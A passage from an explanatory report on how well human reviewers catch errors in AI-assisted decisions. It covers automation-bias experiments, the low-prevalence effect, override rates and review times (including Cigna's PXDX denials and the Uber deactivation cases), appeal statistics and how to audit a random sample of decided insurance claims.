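Participants flagged fewer figures when they had to type in the correct figure. They missed more errors as a result but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click, and the gap disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A claims office creates the same imbalance if accepting the AI's answer takes one click and overriding it requires a written explanation. The insurer can reduce the imbalance by asking for a reason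 in both cases, as in the sample log. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct those the first flags.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants may already have been doing their best, or £0.75 may have been too little, especially when only one person in ten could win it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of salaries or annual bonuses. But it fits the pattern of errors, because a bonus does not help participants who misunderstand the rules.

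The AI's early accuracy also made no meaningful difference to how well people did afterwards. The researchers had expected three correct answers at the start to make people trust the AI and three wrong ones to make them suspicious.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them later checked the tables. In this smaller group, attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age and sex. People with less favorable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait that skeptical people share might explain the difference.

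Skepticism helped in a test where the AI was wrong on four of seven tables, but that doesn't show that an insurer needs skeptical reviewers. At the invented insurer, the AI gives 24 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so a reviewer who objects a little too readily has many more chances to do harm.

The experiment had no group that read the tables without the AI's answers, so it shows how many errors people missed but not how many they would have avoided on their own. Some of the misses were probably due to automation bias and some to the difficulty of the questions.

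### Professionals choosing applicants for jobs and loans

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents an AI from discriminating, with participants who make such decisions at work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

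The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each did a simulated job, adding up numbers for five minutes, and took a simulated loan, in a game where they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train two types of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

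Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants and earned money based on how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic AI. The researchers told those who saw grades which AI had produced them, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

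Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI slightly favored women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, by about the same amount with either AI or without one.

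Yet these professionals often rejected the AI's suggestions. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher overall than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behavior as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

People can disagree with an AI often and still pass on its bias. An auditor can't detect this bias from a single choice, because there may be good reasons to prefer a particular man to a particular woman. It appears only when someone compares many choices, so an auditor who re-decides claims one by one should also compare the results for different groups of customers.

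In interviews, 13 of the professionals said that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and rarely learned whether a decision had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

In a smaller study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) looked at what experts do when they have too much to check. They ran workshops for four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. A language model had graded 82 student answers, and the experts had 20 minutes to check the grades, less than 15 seconds per answer.

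Many reviewers tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Others concentrated on borderline grades, on places where they thought the AI was weak, or on tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. The researchers wanted to design a better screen for reviewers, not to measure what share of errors they caught. Still, the workshops suggest that when time is short, reviewers choose for themselves what to check.

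### Why people miss more when targets are rare

People who search for something miss it more often when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a laboratory task similar to searching luggage for weapons. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

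Later experiments reproduced the effect, but one also found a simple way to reduce it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Experiment | Missed when half of the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
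|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 7% | 30% (1 image in 100) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, without corrections | 10% | 31% (1 in 50) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, with corrections | 4% | 10% (1 in 50) |

The people who could correct their answers had missed 27% of the rare targets before they used the correction key. They had noticed many of these targets, but too late to stop themselves from pressing "absent" again. However, *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that corrections made only a marginal difference in later studies with harder searches.

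In the most relevant replication, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

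The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But if people simply tried harder when real patients depended on them, results should have been better in the clinic.

Researchers explain the effect with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence they require before they report a target. Both follow from the hit rate (the share of targets found) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases reported as targets):

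Sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the laboratory, the radiologists had a hit rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 27%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.79 and a criterion of −0.28. In the clinic, the rates were 70% and 20%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.37 and a criterion of 0.16. The higher criterion means they required more evidence in the clinic before raising an alarm. Their sensitivity was also lower there, but with only 100 scans this could be due to chance.

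Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people required much stronger evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The results did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true shift could be smaller.

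If rarity mainly changes the criterion, meaning how readily reviewers report an error, then reviewers who miss errors have not necessarily lost the ability to recognize them. A firm could then catch more errors just by making reviewers more suspicious, but they would also override more correct outputs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods tried to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only mixing in short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done worked, and it also raised false alarms.

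Feedback can also make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. The bankers and recruiters reasonably asked for feedback, but reviewers might learn to stop looking for errors if a claims system displayed "correct" after each recommendation they accepted. A monthly report on the errors they missed seems safer, though there is little research on delayed feedback.

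*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The insurer's AI is wrong in 4% of cases, but some kinds of error are rarer than that. It might misread a plumber's invoice in only one case in 1,000, so a reviewer with 500 cases a month would meet that error about once every two months.

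### Whether oversight can make a faulty system look safe

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can legitimize faulty systems. If people can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to oversee it leaves its errors in place and makes its use easier to defend.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* makes a similar argument about AI in general. It cites strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the AI's errors. In the kitchen floor case, a denial letter that mentioned a review by an experienced employee might persuade the customer not to appeal.

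The article also asks how a doctor who is right 80% of the time could improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time. It is possible, but only if the doctor leaves most of the AI's correct answers alone. For *D* to exceed *B* in the two-by-two table:

False override rate < catch rate × AI's error rate / (1 − AI's error rate)

If the doctor catches half of the AI's errors, the false override rate must stay below 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 5.6%. This limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate. At the insurer, where the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, reviewers who catch half of its errors must keep their false override rate below 2.1%.

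Researchers who study what makes oversight effective offer the main reply to Green. They accept that oversight often fails but look for causes that a firm can change. Faas and colleagues summarize the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed. These conditions appeared earlier in the data protection supervisor's wording. The right-hand column applies them to the kitchen floor claim.

| Condition | Meaning | The reviewer of the kitchen floor claim |
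|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person has the means to intervene | Could override any recommendation |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognize a problem and deal with it | Had the invoice, but may not have understood its importance |
| Self-control | The person is in charge of their own actions, and not, for example, exhausted | Unknown |
| Fitting intentions | The person is motivated to do the job properly | Unknown |

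The experiments suggest how each condition can fail. Beck's participants lacked epistemic access when they did not understand the rules on emissions. The professionals who put their employer first may have lacked fitting intentions, at least about discrimination. Self-control can fail even in people who are well and sober. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attribute most missed rare targets to drifting attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

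The reply rebuts the claim that human oversight is bound to fail, but it is less convincing when a firm checks the conditions only on paper. A firm can easily confirm causal power from a job description, but the best evidence that reviewers know enough to recognize errors is that they do recognize them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a summary of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues similarly say that firms can make oversight effective only by repeatedly evaluating and adjusting it. Their suggested measures include how well people detect and override wrong outputs. Green's objection therefore still applies to a firm that advertises its human review but has never measured how well it works.

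### What carries over to a claims office

None of the percentages above is a good estimate of an insurer's catch rate. Claims staff know their policies far better than crowdworkers know emissions rules, so they should catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on a rule. But Beck's participants worked on the ten tables for about nine minutes, which left little time for boredom and fatigue to develop, whereas claims reviewers do the same work for months.

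The effects of error type and effort probably apply beyond emissions reports, since neither depends on anything specific to those reports. Claims reviewers, for example, would probably find a wrong date more easily than a misapplied exclusion. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would reject an AI's recommendations less often if doing so required extra paperwork, but they leave the question to future research.

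The low-prevalence effect is harder to apply to claims review. Most of the evidence comes from people looking for objects in images, while a claims reviewer reads documents and judges whether a recommendation is right. Reviewers also seldom find out whether they were correct. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they showed the opposite effect, stretching a category to include more items as it became rarer. A claims reviewer who rarely sees a bad recommendation might likewise start to object to good ones. An auditor should therefore measure false overrides as carefully as missed errors.

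The result on corrections suggests that firms could improve review at little expense by letting reviewers reopen a decision until the letter goes out. The kitchen floor denial took effect two seconds after the reviewer accepted it, but the letter went out only the next day. Reviewers could use that time to fix slips they noticed just after accepting a decision. This would not help a reviewer who believed the leak was slow.

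The hospital study deserves the most weight because its participants were professionals doing their normal work and did not know which cases were tests. They did much worse than in the laboratory. An insurer that tests its reviewers in a training room, with errors in half of the files, will probably overestimate how many errors they catch in their daily work.

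## What override rates, review times and appeals can show

A firm that has never tested its reviewers can still use its decision log to calculate how often they override the AI, how long they take and how many customers appeal. These figures cost the firm little, and they can prove that a review failed; for example, a doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds is not reading the files. The figures are much weaker evidence that a review worked, because good and bad reviewers can produce the same numbers.

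### Two teams with the same override rate

The invented insurer's AI makes 120,000 recommendations a year, and 4,800 (4%) are wrong. Its reviewers override 3,600 of the 120,000 (3%). Both teams below fit these totals.

| | AI alone | Accurate team | Inaccurate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors that reviewers correct (*D*) | 0 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers spoil (*B*) | 0 | 600 | 3,000 |
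| AI errors that remain (*C*) | 4,800 | 1,800 | 4,200 |
| Override rate | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Wrong decisions (*B* + *C*) | 4,800 | 2,400 | 7,200 |
| Final error rate | 4% | 2% | 6% |

The accurate team halves the number of wrong decisions. The inaccurate team adds 2,400, so customers would be better off if the insurer sent out the AI's recommendations unchecked.

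The teams differ in the share of their overrides that are right: 83% for the accurate team and 17% for the inaccurate one. Review reduces errors only if that share is above half. With all rates as shares of the reviewed cases:

Final error rate = AI's error rate + override rate − 2 × share of cases with a correct override

For the accurate team, the final error rate is 4% + 3% − 2 × 2.5% = 2%. It would be 1% if every override were right and 7% if every override were wrong. From the AI's error rate and the override rate alone, the insurer can work out only that the final error rate is somewhere in that range.

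The override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, since reviewers can't correct more errors than they have overrides:

Catch rate ≤ override rate / AI's error rate

The ceiling at the insurer is 3% / 4%, or 75%. If reviewers overrode only 0.2% of recommendations, the ceiling would be 5%. The insurer would then know that its review hardly worked, and it would need only a rough estimate of the AI's error rate rather than a second decision on any claim. A high override rate does not similarly show that review works.

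### Comparing reviewers, months and directions

The same reasoning works for individual reviewers if the software assigns claims at random. Each reviewer then handles 6,000 claims a year, and the AI gets about 240 of them wrong. At the team's average rate, a reviewer would override the AI about 180 times a year, though chance alone could usually put the number anywhere between 154 and 206.

A reviewer with 12 overrides must have missed at least about 228 errors, and one with 540 must have overturned at least about 300 correct recommendations. A reviewer with 180 looks normal and could belong to either team in the table. If claims are not assigned at random, the comparison is unfair, because a specialist in fire damage may get the claims that the AI handles worst. Monthly comparisons are also unreliable. A reviewer who handles 500 claims a month would average 15 overrides, but chance alone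 could produce anything from 8 to 22.

A change over time is a reason to investigate, but it has too many possible causes to count as a finding. If the override rate fell from 3% to 1.5%, the vendor might have improved the model, the claims might have become simpler, or reviewers might have stopped checking. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion article, recommends more scrutiny after a spike in overrides, but a sudden drop deserves it too.

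Override rates are more informative when split by direction. Suppose 3,500 of the 3,600 overrides changed a payment to a denial. Reviewers would then have saved at most 100 customers from a wrong denial that year, however well they judged the other claims.

The override rate is also easy to game. If a manager expects a rate of at least 3%, a reviewer who handles 500 claims a month can meet it by overriding 15 where either decision is easy to defend. Where the AI recommends an amount, the reviewer can change $2,000 to $2,010 and record an override. A firm should therefore count an override only when it changes what the customer receives, and report the size of the change alongside the rate.

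### How rarely Polish clerks changed a profile

Clerks using Poland's system for profiling unemployed people changed the computer's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Heavy workloads and some managers discouraged overrides, and clerks feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The rules also made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin.

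Overrides were rare even though dissatisfaction with the profiling system was widespread. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

The national figure also combined offices that worked very differently. In many areas the computer in effect made the decision, while in others clerks treated its result as one part of a wider assessment.

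An override rate can understate human influence too. The Polish system calculated each profile from 24 pieces of data, some of which came from an interview. When clerks asked an unemployed person about the main obstacle to finding work, they had to match the reply to one of 22 set answers. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different answer, and the system would have recorded no override. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff might in some cases adjust decisions to what the unemployed person expected, but it doesn't explain how.

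Claims software can have the same loophole. If a reviewer changes the cause of damage from "leak" to "burst pipe", runs the AI again and accepts the new recommendation, the log will show an acceptance. The insurer can find these cases by searching for claims where a reviewer edited the inputs between two recommendations.

### Whether reviewers had time to read the files

The simplest test of review time is a capacity check. A reviewer at the insurer has about 150 working hours a month for 500 cases:

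150 hours × 60 minutes / 500 cases = 18 minutes per case

Eighteen minutes is a maximum because the 150 hours also include meetings, phone calls and training. With 12 reviewers instead of 20, the maximum would fall to about 11 minutes. An examiner can calculate this from staff numbers and case counts, even if the firm never recorded review times.

If deciding a claim from scratch takes half an hour, as in the earlier examples, the insurer's reviewers cannot be doing that for every claim. This may be reasonable, since a reviewer could spend half an hour on each of 260 difficult claims and five minutes on each of the other 240. But if the insurer tells regulators that a person fully reassesses every claim, the review times show that this statement is false.

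To check individual cases, the firm needs a minimum plausible review time. It can ask a few experienced reviewers to open every required document in a typical file and reach a decision as fast as they can. Any reviewer whose logged time is well below their best must have skipped something. The minimum should vary with the file, since a claim with one receipt takes less reading than one with a 40-page surveyor's report.

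The kitchen floor review took 65 seconds, which is suspicious but not conclusive. An experienced reviewer may know the policy wording by heart and can read a short invoice in nine seconds. The list of opened items is stronger evidence, because the reviewer opened only one of the four photographs, so the other three can't have influenced the decision.

### Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PXDX. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short for careful reading. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported these figures from internal company documents.

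Cigna's PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system used an algorithm to flag claims for tests and treatments that were not on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's illness. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took 10 seconds. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signatures had a legal purpose.

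An average review time of 1.2 seconds could include some careful reviews among many instant ones, but only a few. At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a proper review takes five minutes, 100 hours is enough for at most 1,200, or 0.4% of the denials.

A capacity check would have revealed the problem without timing data. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if the director had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, that would leave an average of less than 10 seconds per claim.

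Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures, which former Cigna doctors said counted only denials. Two members of Cigna health plans later sued in California over the system, The Hospitalist reported.

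The timing shows that doctors could hardly have corrected any mistakes in the flagged claims, but not how many mistakes there were. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the list, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny. If the list was accurate, most of the denials were correct even though nobody read the files. The doctors' signatures would not have protected patients from any errors in it.

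Most review times are harder to interpret. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 gave a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorization, a request for approval before treatment, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organization. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time. They may well have been right, but four minutes is long enough to read a short file, so the figure alone doesn't show that the reviews were inadequate, as 1.2 seconds does.

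### Why a long review may not be careful

Software usually measures how long a case was open, even if the reviewer was at lunch or had 10 claims open at once. The insurer can detect this by adding up each reviewer's logged times. If they total 210 hours in a month with 150 working hours, some reviews overlapped or included time away from the desk.

Even a reviewer who spends the time reading may read the wrong document. The reviewer in the kitchen floor case could have studied the photograph of the stain for 20 minutes and still decided that the leak was slow.

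Longer reviews may also contain more errors, because difficult claims take longer and are easier to get wrong. A firm should therefore compare reviews of similarly difficult claims, or it might conclude that reading slowly causes mistakes. It should also look at the whole range of review times, because the average can be far from the length of any actual review. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each of 450 claims and 57 minutes on each of the other 50 averages six minutes per claim.

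If the firm sets a minimum review time, reviewers can meet it by waiting. Review times are most useful as evidence when reviewers have no target to meet, so it is better to investigate implausibly fast reviews than to enforce a minimum time on screen.

Several other figures from the log have similar strengths and weaknesses.

| Figure | What it supports | What it leaves open | How staff can game it |
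|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Reviewers sometimes recognize that a case is beyond them | Whether they pass on the right cases | Passing on every awkward case |
| Share of documents opened | A reviewer did not use a document that stayed closed | Whether they read the ones they opened | Opening each one for a second |
| Repeated reasons | The same sentence on hundreds of claims suggests that nobody considered them individually | Whether a more specific reason is right | Asking a chatbot to vary the wording |
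| Share of decisions reviewed | How many customers had no human review | The quality of the reviews | Counting batch approvals as reviews |

The share of decisions reviewed matters most when only some cases go to a person. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of an insurer whose AI raises its output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share that people review falls from 10% to 5%. Unreviewed decisions rise from 900 to 4,750 a week, but reviews also rise, from 100 to 250, which looks like an improvement in a report to the board.

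### What Uber could not show about its reviewers

Courts can treat a lack of records as a sign that human review was not real. In a Dutch case under Article 22 of the GDPR, drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for fraud. Uber said its software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialized team then investigated and two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

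The Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq, a Dutch law firm. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers, finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer.

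The appeal judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there were no examples or numbers of drivers whose cases the team had decided on the basis of a conversation after the first warning and temporary block. For the fourth driver, Uber said it had held a personal interview before the deactivation, and this was not disputed. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible.

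Override figures might have helped Uber here. If its log had shown that the team cleared, say, 30% of the drivers the software flagged, it would have been hard to call the reviews symbolic. But the figure would not have shown that the team cleared the right drivers. Similarly, the interview supports the claim that a person took part in the decision, but not that the driver had committed fraud.

The finding also determined what the drivers could learn, because the court read the GDPR's right to information about an automated decision as covering only fully automated ones. Under this interpretation, a firm that persuades a court that its human review is real may also avoid having to explain the algorithm. Metikoš (2023) criticizes the interpretation as too narrow in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it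 to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a much larger sum, €824.99 million, over other automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority that cooperated in the case, says there was a "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions were temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by Euronext. A log entry for each review could help settle such a dispute.

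### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

When a customer appeals and the firm changes its decision, someone has looked at the case again. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, therefore resembles an audit, except that customers choose the cases by appealing.

The best recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. The figures cover all requests, whether or not an insurer used AI.

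People appealed 11.5% of the denials and won 80.7% of those appeals, so successful appeals account for 9.3% of all denials. If every denial had been appealed, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 9.3%, if none of the additional appeals had succeeded, to 97.8%, if all of them had. The data alone can't narrow that range, so they don't show that about 80% of all denials were mistakes.

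The true share is probably below 80%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But appealing takes time, energy and often a doctor's help, and a very ill patient with a strong case may have none of these. KFF's figures for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in 2022 suggest that the selection of cases that get appealed can vary a great deal even within one program.

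| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

Equipment suppliers and patients rarely appealed but usually won when they did. They may have appealed only the clearest cases, or many of the denials they didn't appeal may also have been wrong. Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had the lowest overturn rate at 51.0% and Centene the highest at 95.5%. But Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials, and Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so the two insurers' appeals are hardly comparable.

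A successful appeal does not always prove an error either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents, so the log needs a separate code for new evidence. An appeal can also be wrongly rejected. In one of the PXDX cases, a patient appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that the test had been justified.

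People are least likely to appeal when the amount is small. Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial, and former employees said the PXDX list focused on tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing the system, explained the financial logic to ProPublica, saying an insurer could deny every claim and see which denials people appealed.

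Some customers cannot appeal at all. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Poland's profiling tool denied unemployed people a right of appeal, so counting appeals would not have revealed its errors. Customers also don't complain about mistakes in their favor, so if the household insurer's reviewers wrongly pay 1,000 claims, the appeals team will not hear about them.

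A firm can improve its appeal figures without improving its decisions. It can make the appeal form longer, make "goodwill" payments to the most persistent customers, or record its own mistakes under "new evidence". A falling overturn rate might also mean that appeals handlers have become reluctant to contradict their colleagues.

Individual appeals are still worth studying. If the household insurer overturns 60 denials because the original file already justified payment, it has found at least 60 errors, and the log will show whether the AI or the reviewer made each one. If 25 of the 60 involve the slow-leak exclusion, the insurer knows to examine how that exclusion is being applied.

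### Refused loans and the selective labels problem

A bank can later see whether the customers it lent to repaid, but it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases receive an outcome, or label.

Suppose that an invented bank receives 10,000 applications, and its AI recommends granting 8,000 and refusing 2,000.

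| AI's recommendation | Reviewer's decision | Applications | What the bank later sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Accepts; bank grants the loan | 7,900 | 395 customers default (5%) |
| Grant | Overrides; bank refuses | 100 | Nothing |
| Refuse | Accepts; bank refuses | 1,800 | Nothing |
| Refuse | Overrides; bank grants the loan | 200 | 30 customers default (15%) |

The bank has no outcome for 1,900 applicants. It can't tell how many good customers the AI recommended refusing, or whether the 100 overrides that led to a refusal prevented any losses.

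Outcomes are easy to misread, even where they exist. Of the 200 customers whom reviewers approved against the AI's advice, 15% defaulted, three times the rate for the rest, but the other 170 repaid. Whether the overrides were good decisions depends on how much risk the bank is willing to take. As a group, those loans were a mistake if the bank loses money when more than 10% of customers default, but not if it can afford a 20% default rate.

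The 15% also does not apply to the 1,800 applicants whom both the AI and the reviewer rejected. Reviewers presumably chose the 200 because something in their files, such as a new job, made them look better than the AI's assessment suggested, so the others might have defaulted more often.

The default rate also makes reviewers look better when they are too cautious. Suppose they refused another 1,000 borderline applicants from the first row, of whom 150 would have defaulted. The default rate in that row would fall from 5% to about 3.6%, but the 850 people who would have repaid would not appear in any figure.

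Differences between reviewers can fill part of the gap if the bank assigns applications at random. Suppose a lenient reviewer grants 850 loans out of 1,000 and 47 customers default, while a strict one grants 800 out of 1,000 and 40 default. The lenient reviewer's 50 extra loans led to seven extra defaults, which suggests that about 14% of the borderline applicants whom the strict reviewer would have refused would default. This works only if the lenient reviewer would also approve everyone whom the strict one approves. The estimate is rough because there are so few defaults, and it doesn't cover applicants whom both would refuse.

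More directly, the bank can grant small loans to a random selection of applicants it would otherwise refuse. It then sees whether they repay, but it has to accept some losses and avoid lending to people whom the debt would harm. Credit records may also show that a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid, although that loan may have been smaller or had a different interest rate.

Insurance claims are easier to check than refused loans because they depend on events that have already happened. If a reviewer denied a claim for a burst kitchen pipe, an auditor can use the evidence in the file to decide the claim again. An auditor who reopens a refused loan can check whether the bank followed its lending rules, but not whether the customer would have repaid.

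## Auditing a random sample of decided cases

A random re-review of 400 claims would estimate the hypothetical insurer's final error rate to within about two percentage points. But the sample would contain only about 16 AI errors, so the estimate of the catch rate would be very uncertain. The auditors' own mistakes can also distort that estimate, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this.

### Drawing the sample and hiding the answers

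The audit has six steps:

1. Define the population: which decisions, from which system, between which dates.
2. Draw cases at random from a reconciled list of those decisions.
3. Give the auditor each file as it stood on the day of the decision, with the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's action hidden.
4. Obtain a reference decision for each case, with a second opinion where the audit rules call for one.
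5. Score the AI and the reviewer against the reference decision.
6. Report each rate with an interval, along with the number of cases that nobody could score.

The population should be a list of decisions, since one claim can involve several, and each decision should appear on it once. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, has a similar rule in its *Medicare Program Integrity Manual* (2026). Its auditors leave records of later adjustments off the sampling list so that they can't draw the same claim twice.

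If the log is incomplete, the audit's results apply only to the decisions in it, so the insurer should match the log with the mailing contractor's deliveries before drawing a sample. The US Department of Labor, which has state agencies audit their own unemployment benefits, compares the dollars in the population each state samples from with the dollars the state reports paying. If the two differ by too much, the Department prints a warning beside the state's results, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025).

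Software should make the draw, and someone outside the claims department should run it. With 120,000 decisions and a sample of 400, the software can sort the list by date, pick a random starting point between 1 and 300, and take every 300th decision from there. This spreads the sample over the whole year, which matters if most burst pipes happen in winter. The U.S. Department of Labor requires a new sample every week because unemployment is seasonal too. According to its *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, the department also gives states the selection software and the random starting numbers, so state staff don't choose the cases.

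Reviewers should not know which claims the auditors will see. CMS holds the sampled Medicare claims for a set period so that the contractor can process and pay them before it receives the list.

Auditors must not swap a difficult case for an easier one. In the unemployment audits for the year to June 2023, investigators found errors in 14% of the cases where the claimant answered their questionnaire and in 25% of those where the claimant did not, which they completed from employers' and agency records. The rate for both groups together was 16%, so dropping the claimants who didn't reply would have understated the error rate.

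Hiding the earlier decisions from auditors takes preparation, because the denial letter, the reviewer's notes, the claim's status and any later appeal all reveal the outcome. The insurer can avoid most of these by giving auditors the snapshot of the inputs from the decision log instead of the full claim file. Each auditor should record a decision and a reason before seeing anything else, because seeing the earlier decision would expose them to the same automation bias as the reviewer.

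Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) work at Google, where people and software review online content. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, they suggest a way to check whether seeing an earlier result affects reviewers. A firm can show the earlier result to one group of reviewers, hide it from another, and compare their work. If it can't run an experiment, it can take a group whose procedure changed and compare the change in its work with the change over the same period in a group whose procedure stayed the same. They report no results from this method.

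### What 400 cases can show

Suppose the insurer audits 400 claims and obtains a correct reference decision for every one.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 382 | 2 |
| **AI wrong** | 6 | 10 |

Eight customers received a wrong decision, six because the reviewer missed an AI error and two because the reviewer overrode a correct recommendation. A different random sample would have produced slightly different counts, so each rate needs a confidence interval.

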